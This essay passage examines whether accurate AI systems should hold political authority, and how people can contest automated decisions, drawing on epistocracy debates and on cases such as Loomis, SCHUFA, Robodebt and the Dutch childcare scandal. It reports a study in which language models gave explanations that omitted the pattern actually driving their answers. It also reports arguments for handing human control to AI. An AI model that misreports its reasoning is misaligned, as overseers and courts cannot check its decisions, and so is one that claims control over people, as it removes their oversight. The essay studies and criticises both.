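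Groups that lose power may also struggle to get the system improved. After the abolition of slavery in the United States, critics of education requirements for voting warned that states would have a reason to keep formerly enslaved people uneducated. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* adds that people who benefit from an unequal system can keep their power without creating new barriers, by leaving the existing ones in place.

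A developer could neglect a minority in the same way. In the benefits example, raising accuracy for the minority from 60% to 92% would raise overall accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. Raising accuracy for the majority by about 1.7 points would produce the same gain. If influence depends on the overall score, the developer has an incentive to choose whichever improvement is cheaper.

### What it takes to correct a model

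Supporters of AI reply that a model's bias is easier to measure and correct than a person's. Researchers can give a model the same file thousands of times and change only the name, whereas a judge would soon notice. If they find a bias, the developer can correct it everywhere at once instead of persuading hundreds of judges to change their habits. *Reason* quotes the legal scholar John Danaher as saying that some researchers think governance by algorithm could be less biased than human decision-making.

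This reply is correct about what is possible, but the name test detects only some biases. A cost-prediction algorithm that never saw a patient's race would pass it and still give sick Black patients scores that are too low. To find that kind of bias, researchers need data on race and a separate measure of what the institution cares about, such as illness.

To measure the benefits system's accuracy for the minority to within about five percentage points, the agency would need about 370 claims from that group. A random sample of all claims would have to include about 7,400 to contain that many, so sampling the minority separately would require far fewer claims. The agency would need still more cases to check accuracy for older women or recent immigrants within the group.

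*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* recommends using several names for each group and measuring how much a model's answers vary when nothing about the patient changes. Otherwise, researchers could mistake random variation for bias. It also recommends testing each version in the configuration that people will use. A hospital that changes its prompt would therefore need to test the model again, even if the developer hasn't changed anything.

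Finally, someone must have the authority to require a correction and to decide which inequality to correct first. If the agency in the benefits example leaves those decisions to the developer, a company that profits from a high average score will decide how many mistakes the minority has to accept.

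## Does being more accurate give a system the right to decide?

Suppose an agency's AI system becomes more accurate than its officials for every group of claimants. A claimant could accept that the system is usually right and still ask what gives it the right to refuse a benefit. Philosophers have asked the same question about human experts, and many think that being right is not enough to give an expert the right to decide.

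### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund agrees with epistocrats that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know better than others what should be done. But he asks in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He denies that the people who know better should therefore rule, and calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy.

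Estlund argues that a doctor's right to treat someone comes mainly from the patient's consent, so patients' usual deference to doctors doesn't show that expertise gives a right to decide. A surgeon who knows that an operation would save a competent adult's life still may not perform it if the patient refuses. Most people have never consented to their government, so its power needs some other justification.

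For Estlund, that justification must be acceptable to all qualified points of view, which he calls the qualified acceptability requirement. He disqualifies some views, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule the others, but a view can be mistaken and still qualify. Suppose Catholicism is true, so that Catholics know best what the law should be. Estlund thinks they would still have no right to force atheists to obey on that basis, because an atheist can reasonably doubt that Catholics know best. In a debate on Cato Unbound (2006), he pointed out that the argument gets no better if we replace "Catholics" with "economists".

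Accuracy still matters to Estlund. Tossing a coin to choose between two bills in parliament would be perfectly fair, but few people would feel bound by the result. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer has a duty to hold a convicted prisoner even if the jury made a mistake, partly because trials tend to reach correct verdicts, and Estlund thinks democratic laws have authority for a similar reason. He favors the most accurate procedure that all qualified points of view can accept, but admits that a procedure some of them cannot accept might be more accurate.

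Whether an AI system could meet the requirement therefore depends on the task. A reasonable person could hardly deny that DeepMind's model predicted hurricane tracks better than the official forecasts did in 2026. Nobody could produce a similar record to show that a system writes fairer budgets. Even a perfect record on hurricane tracks would justify only trust in the forecasts. A mayor needs legal authority to order an evacuation, and a forecast can't provide it.

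### Could any government meet the requirement?

Mulligan replies in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* that Estlund's standard would rule out democracy too. He proposes a viability constraint, under which an objection to epistocracy is sound only if it doesn't also defeat democracy. He argues that Estlund's demographic objection fails this test because electorates may be biased too. By Condorcet's theorem, a group of more than 2,633 voters who are each right 52% of the time does better than a despot who is right 98% of the time. But voters may share biases that destroy this advantage. Mulligan cites surveys in which the American public was more hostile to foreign trade than economists were, and studies finding that racism cost Barack Obama votes in 2008.

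Estlund tries to avoid this conclusion by treating equal suffrage as the default. Majorities rule over minorities, but unequal votes put some people permanently under the rule of others, and he thinks this extra inequality needs extra justification. Mulligan finds this default odd. He argues that if the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants power over others, the natural default is no government at all.

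Mulligan is most convincing about objections that rest on no evidence. Estlund would let people reject epistocracy because of a bias that nobody has identified and perhaps nobody could test for. Anyone could reject any AI system or human official on the same grounds. Mulligan would require an objector to have some evidence, which seems a fair standard for AI too. Objections to many AI systems would still meet it, because researchers have found flaws in those systems, such as mistakes that several models share.

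The economist Bryan Caplan replied more bluntly in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people around too, and asked whether it isn't more arrogant to do so without knowing better. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agreed that majorities are bosses and that some bosses are legitimate, but insisted that "because I know best" doesn't make anyone a legitimate boss.

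Brennan concedes in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that epistocracy seems to fail the requirement, but he still prefers it to universal suffrage. He avoids the expert/boss fallacy by arguing that incompetence can disqualify people from power, without claiming that competence entitles anyone to it. This reply is clever, as Caplan said in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, but it does little to justify giving power to AI systems. Showing that an official is incompetent gives the agency a reason to replace them, but the replacement could be a better official rather than an AI system.

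### A worse plan that people will carry out

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen thinks Estlund reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, he argues that the qualified acceptability requirement doesn't block every kind of epistocracy. Suppose most citizens are Nazis and a few are not. Nazi views are disqualified, so the requirement doesn't protect the majority from rule by the enlightened few. He also points out that Estlund considers only some forms of epistocracy. For example, teachers' votes might count for more on school policy and judges' votes for more on criminal justice, without anyone having more power overall.

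He offers another reason expertise doesn't imply authority. The way a group makes a decision can affect which options are available to it, because people may work harder to carry out a decision they helped to make. Experts could therefore pick the best of their options and still do worse than ordinary citizens who pick a mediocre one from a better set.

Suppose an AI system designs a vaccination program that would save 1,000 lives if everyone took part, but only 60% do because people resent having a machine impose it. A citizens' assembly designs a program that would save 800 lives if everyone took part, and 90% do. If lives saved are proportional to participation, the system's program saves 600 and the assembly's saves 720. Even if the system predicted the resentment and copied the assembly's program, people would resent that program too if the system imposed it.

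The objection depends on how people react. If 80% would take part in the system's program, the program would save 800 lives and the objection would no longer hold. The objection also applies mainly to a system that imposes decisions. The assembly could ask the same system for advice and get a better program without losing participants, as long as people still saw the program as their own.

### Would a perfect machine make us less equal?

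Some philosophers object to unequal power even when it leads to better decisions. Niko Kolodny argued in 2014 that people have a reason to object to being someone's social inferior, as a servant is to a master, even a kind one. When citizens have an equal opportunity to influence political decisions, none of them is politically inferior to another. Daniel Viehoff argued in the same year that democratic decisions have authority because obeying them lets citizens settle disagreements without unequal power affecting the outcome. Friends who disagree about where to live shouldn't let the richer one decide, and Viehoff thinks citizens have a similar duty to one another.

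Both arguments concern relations between people, so they apply less clearly to AI than to an educated elite. If nobody controlled a system, obeying it wouldn't make anyone a servant of anyone else. Two friends might let an app choose a restaurant and remain equals. But in practice, a company trains the system and an official configures it. If a legislature gave that system 50 votes, its owner could have far more influence than any other citizen. Kolodny objects to this kind of inequality. A small weighted vote raises the same problem to a lesser degree.

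Advice from an AI system raises the question of who has the right to decide only in some circumstances. A forecast that anyone can read and question doesn't give its author authority over the readers. It would be different if only the governing party could use the system, or if the system were so persuasive that nobody could resist whoever controlled it.

The objection from self-government is that a people should make its own laws, even if someone else would make better ones. Most adults would refuse a guardian who chose their job and spouse, even if the choices turned out well. The objection applies to rule by AI even when nobody controls the system. If an AI system has a weighted vote, the force of the objection depends on how often that vote decides the outcome and whether citizens can take it away. A people can take advice from an AI system and still govern itself, just as a person can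 consult a lawyer and still run their own life.

Donahue argues that epistocracy gives a people too little opportunity to build a record of meaningful collective moral achievement. He calls this the Collective Moral Achievement Objection. The campaign to abolish the British slave trade illustrates this. If an accurate machine had ordered abolition in 1787, the trade would have ended 20 years earlier, but the British would have had no part in the decision.

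The example also shows how much harm the objection could allow. Ending the trade 20 years earlier would have spared hundreds of thousands of Africans from British slave ships, and it would be grotesque to tell them that the British needed time to achieve something. Donahue's argument is more persuasive where delay harms few people, or where the people who would suffer from a mistake are also the ones making the decision.

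If an AI system ruled a people, they would have little left to achieve beyond the decision to create it. Giving the system a weighted vote would leave them more to achieve, and an advisory system might even help them achieve it, as a guide helps climbers who still have to climb the mountain. But a parliament that approved every recommendation without debate would achieve very little, even if the system's role was officially advisory.

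### A forecast doesn't choose the goal

Suppose a health ministry can afford one of two programs, and an AI system predicts their effects perfectly.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented each year | 100 | 30 |
| Typical age of the people saved | 80 | 20 |
| Extra years each of them lives | 5 | 60 |
| Total years of life saved | 500 | 1,800 |

Suppose a ministry knows everything about the effects of two programs, and program A saves more lives while program B saves more years of life. The ministry still has to decide whether saving a young person matters more than saving an older one, and a better forecast wouldn't help it decide.

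One solution is to let citizens choose the goals and experts choose the means. Jeffrey's *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion* attributes a system of this kind to the philosopher Thomas Christiano. Facts and values don't separate cleanly in practice, which complicates giving the experts' role to an accurate AI system, even though it would seem well suited to it. If the developer in the example had built the system to report only deaths prevented, the ministry would have seen 100 against 30 and chosen program A without noticing that it had made a value judgment. Similarly, a system that labels a bridge "unsafe" has to use a risk cutoff that somebody chose.

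People also revise their goals when they learn what achieving them would require. A town might vote for zero traffic deaths and change its mind on learning that this would mean a speed limit of 10 miles per hour. So the ministry or the town should ask the system for probabilities and several measures of each option's effects. It should then let elected officials reconsider the goals when they see the results, rather than fix the goals once and leave the rest to the system.

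*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) divides deciding how an AI system should behave into three tasks: identifying the relevant reasons, judging how strong each one is, and combining them into a verdict. Reasonable people disagree about all three, and nobody has a method that would prove one side right. Steingrüber and Baum call this a "justificatory gap". Since we can't be certain which values are correct, we can't justify a system's values by showing that they are the correct ones. Supporters of democracy want to justify them by giving everyone affected a say. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this is enough, and suggest combining expert judgment with public participation.

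In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, a supercomputer interviews a single voter and then decides, on the public's behalf, who should run the country. Real systems can already predict how people would rate statements about policy, and those predictions can be checked against the actual ratings. But Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that the will of a whole people is indeterminate. What people say they want depends on the question, the options and whether they have discussed the issue with others, so a system has no single correct answer to predict. They would use such systems as compasses that help people explore their disagreements, and they warn against making the results binding.

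### Don't democracies already defer to experts?

Central bankers set interest rates and regulators approve drugs, although nobody elected them. If a democracy can give this much power to experts, it may seem arbitrary to refuse it to a more accurate machine. This is the best reply to the objections above, because most people who raise them accept central banks. Mulligan adds that American agencies write rules that carry criminal penalties. The public can comment on a proposed rule, but the agency doesn't have to follow the comments.

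Jeffrey defends a version of this arrangement that she calls limited epistocracy, in which expert institutions have authority within their own field because of what they know. She imagines merging the National Weather Service with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), so that a finding by the forecasters would automatically activate FEMA's emergency powers. No governor or president would first have to declare an emergency. An AI system could easily take the forecasters' place.

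Her main real-world example is weaker. She argues that the World Trade Organization's ruling on the European Union's ban on seal products was binding because of the organization's expertise. But a simpler explanation is that governments had agreed by treaty to accept its rulings. The case also depended partly on whether the ban protected public morals, and trade experts have no special knowledge of morals.

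Jeffrey distinguishes between agencies that get their authority from elected officials and those that get it from expertise alone. In the first case, an AI system's accuracy gives a legislature a good reason to grant it power, but the system has no claim to power until the legislature does so. Landa and Pevnick (2019) go further and argue that a well-functioning representative democracy is itself a form of epistocracy that escapes the usual objections. On either view, expertise gains power through democratic institutions.

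The Bank of England shows what makes such a grant of power legitimate. Its Monetary Policy Committee has a mandate that someone else wrote, a duty to give reasons, and power that elected officials can take back. The British government sets an inflation target of 2%, and the committee sets interest rates to meet it. The committee publishes minutes that explain its decisions, and if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to write to the government explaining why and what the Bank will do. Committee members serve fixed terms, the government can override the committee in extreme circumstances, and Parliament can change the law.

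An AI system could have a mandate as narrow as the Bank's. But the legislature would have to specify which version of the system it was giving power to, since an update could change how the system makes decisions. It would also have to define the goal in more detail than is usual for a committee. The Bank's members use judgment about how much unemployment to tolerate while they bring inflation down, but a system would get its answer from its developer unless the legislature supplied one.

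An AI system is easier to remove than a governor in that an agency can switch it off without holding a hearing or paying a pension, but it may be harder to remove if the staff who used to do the work have left. The threat of removal gives a governor who wants to keep the job and a good reputation a motive to take care, but we can't assume it gives a system one. The agency would have to hold a person responsible for the system and give that person the power to stop it.

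Language models can write reasons for any decision, but those reasons may not be what produced it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to answer A on new questions, but they consistently left the pattern out of their explanations. Newer models may explain their answers more accurately, and people also misreport their own motives. But a court reviewing an agency still needs reasons it can check against the evidence, whoever wrote them.

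Jeffrey adds the condition that expert institutions issue only directives that leave people several ways to comply, so that citizens stay involved in decisions. An AI system could meet this condition. If it found a factory's emissions too high, it could let the owners choose between installing filters, changing the fuel and shortening the factory's hours. The owners would still have to obey, but they would keep some control over how.

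### What people say they would accept

Many people seem open to giving AI political power. In a survey of 2,769 people in 11 countries, published by IE University in Spain in 2021, 51% of the Europeans said they would replace some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. Support was 66% in Spain, but 69% of people in the United Kingdom were opposed. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that surveys about 1,000 people at a time across dozens of countries, has reported that people tend to trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, though people can trust a chatbot's answers without wanting to obey it.

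Experiments suggest that people care how much power an AI system has. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich randomly assigned 572 people to read about European Union decisions made by politicians, by AI alone, or by both together. Participants rated the politicians' decisions as the most open to citizens' participation. They rated the quality of the process and the policies the same whether politicians decided alone or with AI. But they tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. The study dates from 2020, before most people had used a chatbot, so opinions may have changed.

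Even overwhelming support wouldn't make rule by AI legitimate. A majority might support letting a system decide asylum claims because nobody in the majority will make one. People may also support AI rule because they are angry at politicians or imagine a system that never fails. Estlund's requirement concerns what all qualified points of view *could* accept, while a survey measures only what a sample of people do accept when asked. For the same reason, a legitimate system could be unpopular. Surveys are more useful for assessing Lippert-Rasmussen's argument, which depends on whether people will cooperate.

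### The dispute over superintelligence

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies began arguing in public about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over authority to such systems, and in many cases should. In Mills's summary, they argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational, or even unethical. They compare handing over control to driving less once self-driving cars are safer.

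This is close to McEvoy's argument that officials have a duty to use the better method, but it extends that duty from consulting a system to giving it control. The comparison with self-driving cars doesn't support that extension. Passengers choose the destination and can stop using the car, and governments decide which cars may use the roads. The car has authority over the driving because people gave it that task.

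Rival executives objected to the whole idea. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already criticized a "silent consensus" that AI will take over from people as the driving force in society. He told an audience at Harvard that the consensus exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think such a takeover is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

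Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never "sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it.

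Amodei and Altman have stated almost the same position on handing governance to AI. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a terrible idea", and Altman had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". They also agree that accuracy alone doesn't settle the matter. Mills noted that Amodei expects people will often want to keep control, even where AI would decide better.

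It is harder to say where governing begins. Amodei distinguishes it from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. None of those examples involves public power, but deciding benefit claims is also a task, and it determines what the state will do for citizens. Some of Amodei's earlier remarks are also difficult to classify. In February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and in a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that his reply did not address his previous remarks.

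On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. A limit on capability also wouldn't stop an institution from giving too much power to a weaker system like SKAI, which is far from superintelligent but already has a vote.

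## How can a person contest a decision by a model that is usually right?

Even if a legislature has properly authorized an agency to use an AI system, some of the system's decisions will be wrong. If the system refuses a million benefit claims and 95% of the refusals are correct, 50,000 people are wrongly denied the benefit. They need contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed, but the system's good record makes each of them harder to believe.

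### The presumption against the person who appeals

Suppose a claimant appeals a refusal with a letter from an employer, and claimants are five times as likely to have such a letter if the refusal was wrong as if it was right. A reviewer who trusts the system's record starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the refusal was correct. The letter lowers the odds to 19 to 5, so the refusal still has a 79% chance of being correct, and the reviewer upholds it. This reviewer would reject every appeal with evidence this strong, even while estimating that about one in five is justified.

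If the system were 95% accurate, a claimant would need evidence more than 19 times as likely to exist if the refusal was wrong as if it was right. At 99% accuracy, the evidence would have to be more than 99 times as likely. Improving the system's accuracy therefore makes every appeal harder to win without helping claimants find better evidence.

However, the reviewer has started from the wrong odds. The 95% figure describes all refusals, and people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose 20% of wrongly refused claimants appeal, compared with 1% of correctly refused ones. The agency then receives 10,000 justified appeals and 9,500 unjustified ones, so an appealed refusal has a 51% chance of being wrong before anyone reads the evidence, and the letter raises that chance to 84%.

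The odds a reviewer should start from, that a refusal was correct, depend on who appeals. If correctly refused claimants were just as likely to appeal as wrongly refused ones, those odds would be 19 to 1 again. The agency can learn the real odds only if reviewers judge at least some appeals without relying on the system's track record. If they always rely on it, they will reject nearly every appeal, and the low reversal rate will make the system look accurate.

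### Why an unusual case needs its own odds

Suppose 10,000 of the million refusals concern seasonal workers who receive most of their pay at once, and half of those refusals are wrong. The system could still be right 95% of the time overall, but a reviewer hearing a seasonal worker's appeal should start by assuming at least a 50% chance that the refusal was wrong. As with minorities, overall accuracy can hide a high error rate, but an unusual person may not belong to any group that the agency has thought to measure.

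Lawyers and statisticians call the choice of comparison group the reference class problem. A claimant might be a seasonal worker, a parent and a recent immigrant, and the system's accuracy could differ among these groups. A narrow group resembles the claimant more closely but may contain too few cases to measure. According to *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022), some legal scholars think this difficulty limits the value of statistical models in court, while another suggests choosing the group by the methods statisticians use to choose between models.

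Evidence about a group can also support a different claim from the one in dispute. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which 74% of burglars have a prior conviction, compared with 1% of the population. Learning that someone has a conviction therefore makes it 74 times as likely that they have committed *some* burglary. But a court has to decide whether they committed a particular one, and the conviction is much weaker evidence of that.

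*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that decision makers can use good average performance to justify treating a few exceptional people badly. It would require them to show that a rule suitably balances individual circumstances, harm and uncertainty before they apply it to someone. An agency with a million claims could hardly do this for each one. It would be more practical to let a claimant point out a relevant difference, such as seasonal pay, and then require the agency to show that the system handled it properly.

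### What would show that the model was wrong?

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong. Suppose a bank lends only to people with more than a 90% chance of repaying, and it refuses two applicants. The first applicant's data justify an estimate of 85%, and the second's justify 95%. Only the second can object that the bank has misapplied its own standard. But the first would probably have repaid too, so refusing them was probably a mistake in the ordinary sense.

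Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision maker to reverse a decision under its own standards:

| Evidence | Example | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect data | The file lists a debt that the applicant has already paid | Access to the file |
| Decisive evidence that the model ignored | A student accused of cheating has a recording of the work being done | A reviewer who will look at it |
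| Equally good models that disagree | Another model with the same support would approve the loan | Access to other models, or an expert who has it |

The third kind is the most debatable. Equally accurate models often give different results in borderline cases, so if one conflicting result were enough to overturn a decision, almost everyone near the cutoff could win. But a conflicting result is at least a good reason to have a person review the case.

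An explanation of how the model works is usually weaker evidence. Suppose it shows that an applicant would have had a better chance of approval by asking for a *larger* loan. This seems absurd and suggests that the model is wrong about some cases similar to the applicant's. But according to Freiesleben and colleagues, it doesn't establish that the model was wrong about this applicant.

### What an appeal requires

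A usable right to appeal has at least five parts. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) uses administrative law as a model and discusses the first two parts, as well as who should review a decision.

1. **Notice.** People must know that someone has made a decision about them, that a model played a part, and how to ask for a review.
2. **Reasons.** They need to know what the decision depended on, in enough detail to dispute it.
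3. **Access to data.** They must be able to see what the agency recorded about them, because an explanation may accurately describe how the model used a false fact.
4. **A reviewer with power and time.** Someone must be able to reverse the decision and have long enough to understand the case.
5. **A remedy.** The agency must pay the benefit or restore the job soon enough for it to help.

An appeal can fail at any stage. If each of five stages works for 80% of the people who reach it, only about a third of those with a good case will get a remedy. An agency that improves only its explanations may therefore help few people.

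### Loomis and the Houston teachers

The best-known American case concerns COMPAS, the risk tool in the dispute over unequal false alarm rates. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge mentioned Loomis's high COMPAS scores in ruling out probation, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, partly because the developer kept the formula secret.

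The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It held that judges may consider the scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The scores also can't determine whether someone can safely live in the community under supervision. Judges must explain what other factors support the sentence, and reports that contain the scores must include written warnings, including one that the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.

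Loomis could check the answers to 21 questions in the report, such as the number of previous arrests, but not how the formula weighted them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought this gave him enough opportunity to challenge the scores. Checking the answers would help someone whose arrest count was wrong, but not someone whose correct count was weighted too heavily. The state's corrections department expected staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool doesn't take into account.

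The sentencing judge later said the sentence would have been the same without the scores. If that is true, correcting them would not have helped Loomis. But a judge may not know how much a score mattered. The bail experiments showed that a model's actual influence can differ from its formal influence. Requiring other reasons for a sentence doesn't prevent a score from affecting how a judge weighs those reasons.

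Houston's school district scored teachers with a secret model that estimated how much they had improved pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. In 2017, a federal court in Texas let the teachers take their due process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to check whether the district had calculated their scores correctly. The district later agreed in a settlement not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

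The teachers won because they couldn't check their scores, not because the model was inaccurate. The same court rejected their claim that using the model was irrational, since the constitution lets governments use quite blunt tools. A more accurate model would have had the same legal problem if teachers still couldn't check their scores.

### When a score is the decision

European law offers broader protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such decisions, people can generally demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome, as *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) explains. The word "solely" originally seemed to leave a large gap, because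 a company might avoid these duties by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends.

The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a low score. The agency argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

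Without the court's ruling, the applicant might have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say that it hadn't decided anything. The court didn't define how much reliance is "strong", but its reasoning matters for any plan to tie influence to accuracy. An institution that relies more heavily on a score as the score's record improves may turn it into a decision that people have a right to contest.

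### What the person must be told

In a 2025 case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court explained what people are entitled to know. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The customer's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), and Dun & Bradstreet had not adequately explained the result.

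The Court of Justice of the European Union says in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the company must describe the procedure it actually used so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may help. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer can see. Loomis had no such process for getting access to the COMPAS formula.

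Knowing what would have changed the result is most useful for finding incorrect data. A customer who earns €2,100 a month and learns that €1,800 would have been enough may realize that the company recorded her income as €1,200. The information is less useful if the data is correct but the model misjudges people like her. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a broader warning by Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale that even an accurate explanation is not meaningful if the person can't use it to contest or correct the decision.

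### Article 86 and its uncertain start

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets a person affected by a decision demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements, according to the text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The right applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used in employment, education, migration, policing and access to essential services, whether or not people also take part in the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not itself require anyone to reconsider the decision.

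In 2026 it became harder to determine when Article 86 of the AI Act takes effect. The Act became generally applicable on August 2. The amendments published in July did not postpone Article 86, but they did postpone the rules that classify the systems it covers as high-risk. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. Article 86 therefore seems to apply already, but an organization could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

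The AI Act generally applies to high-risk systems put into service before the new rules start only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. Enforcement may also be uneven, because several countries had yet to appoint authorities to supervise some AI systems, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide by the Future of Privacy Forum.

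### Three public failures

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm a simple calculation can do. From 2015 to 2019, the government looked for overpaid benefits by spreading people's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits only in the other half would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and to have claimed too much. The government demanded A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people who did not owe it, and collected about A$751 million.

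Inaccuracy caused the false debts, and they were hard to contest because the burden of proof was reversed. People had to find payslips, sometimes years old, to show that they owed nothing. Some people appealed successfully. From March 2017, a member of the administrative appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government neither challenged those rulings in court nor stopped the scheme, so each successful appeal corrected only one person's debt.

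Inaccuracy was a smaller part of the problem in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority selected claims for checking with a model that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then demanded back a whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros, over minor errors such as a missing signature. Parents had to prove they were entitled to the money, often without learning what was missing from their files. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state has since recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims.

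The reversed burden of proof and the lack of an effective appeal caused most of this harm, while the model helped determine who suffered it. Parents could go to court, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court upheld the rule that a small error could cost them the whole allowance. That rule would have ruined families even if the model had identified paperwork errors perfectly.

England's 2020 exam grades failed in a third way. After the pandemic canceled exams, the regulator, Ofqual, combined teachers' rankings of their pupils with each school's past results. This kept the national distribution of grades close to that of earlier years, but an outstanding pupil at a school that had never had a top grade had little chance of getting one. About 39% of A-level grades were lower than teachers had recommended. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) records that the government abandoned the algorithm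 after its disadvantages for state school pupils became public.

The main problem was that the algorithm was inaccurate about individuals and the appeals process was inadequate, since pupils could not appeal directly and schools could appeal only on limited grounds. Nobody can calculate how many grades were wrong, because nobody took the exams. Teachers' grades had also been generous. After the government switched to them, about 38% of A-level entries in England got an A or A*, compared with about 25% the year before. The switch therefore raised many other grades besides those the algorithm had set too low.

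### Are people any easier to challenge?

Human decisions can be just as hard to contest. An official may not know why one claimant seemed less believable than another, and can invent a respectable reason afterwards. Bias is often easier to detect in a model, and *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) predicts that the use of race or sex will be easier to prove in court when an algorithm made the decision. But this helps only if the person appealing, or someone acting for them, can examine the system.

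It can also be easier to get a case reconsidered by a model than by an official, who might be reluctant to admit a mistake. If an agency recorded the wrong income, it can correct the number and rerun the model in seconds. But the Houston district said that correcting one teacher's data would require a new analysis of the whole district and could change other teachers' scores. With a language model, an agency should also run the original and corrected files several times each, because random variation could change the answer.

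The cost of appeals is a more serious objection. In the benefits example, 19,500 appeals at an hour each would require about 12 full-time reviewers for a year. That seems cheap for a system that handles a million refusals, but complicated appeals could take days, and groundless appeals might delay valid ones.

Reviewers can improve on a system that is more accurate than they are, because the system is often wrong in the cases people appeal. Suppose the reviewers are right in only 80% of appeals, while the system is right in 95% of all refusals. The reviewers would correct 8,000 of the 10,000 wrong refusals that were appealed and mistakenly reverse 1,900 of the 9,500 correct ones, leaving 6,100 more correct decisions than before. They would still miss the 40,000 wrongly refused people who never appealed.

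### Appeals as error data

Appeals can also reveal mistakes the agency would otherwise never see. A wrongly refused claimant who gives up looks the same in the records as one who was not entitled to the benefit. If the claimant instead appeals and wins, the agency learns that the refusal was wrong, and often why. If the cause was seasonal pay, the agency can look for the same mistake in other seasonal workers' refusals and correct it, even for those who never appealed.

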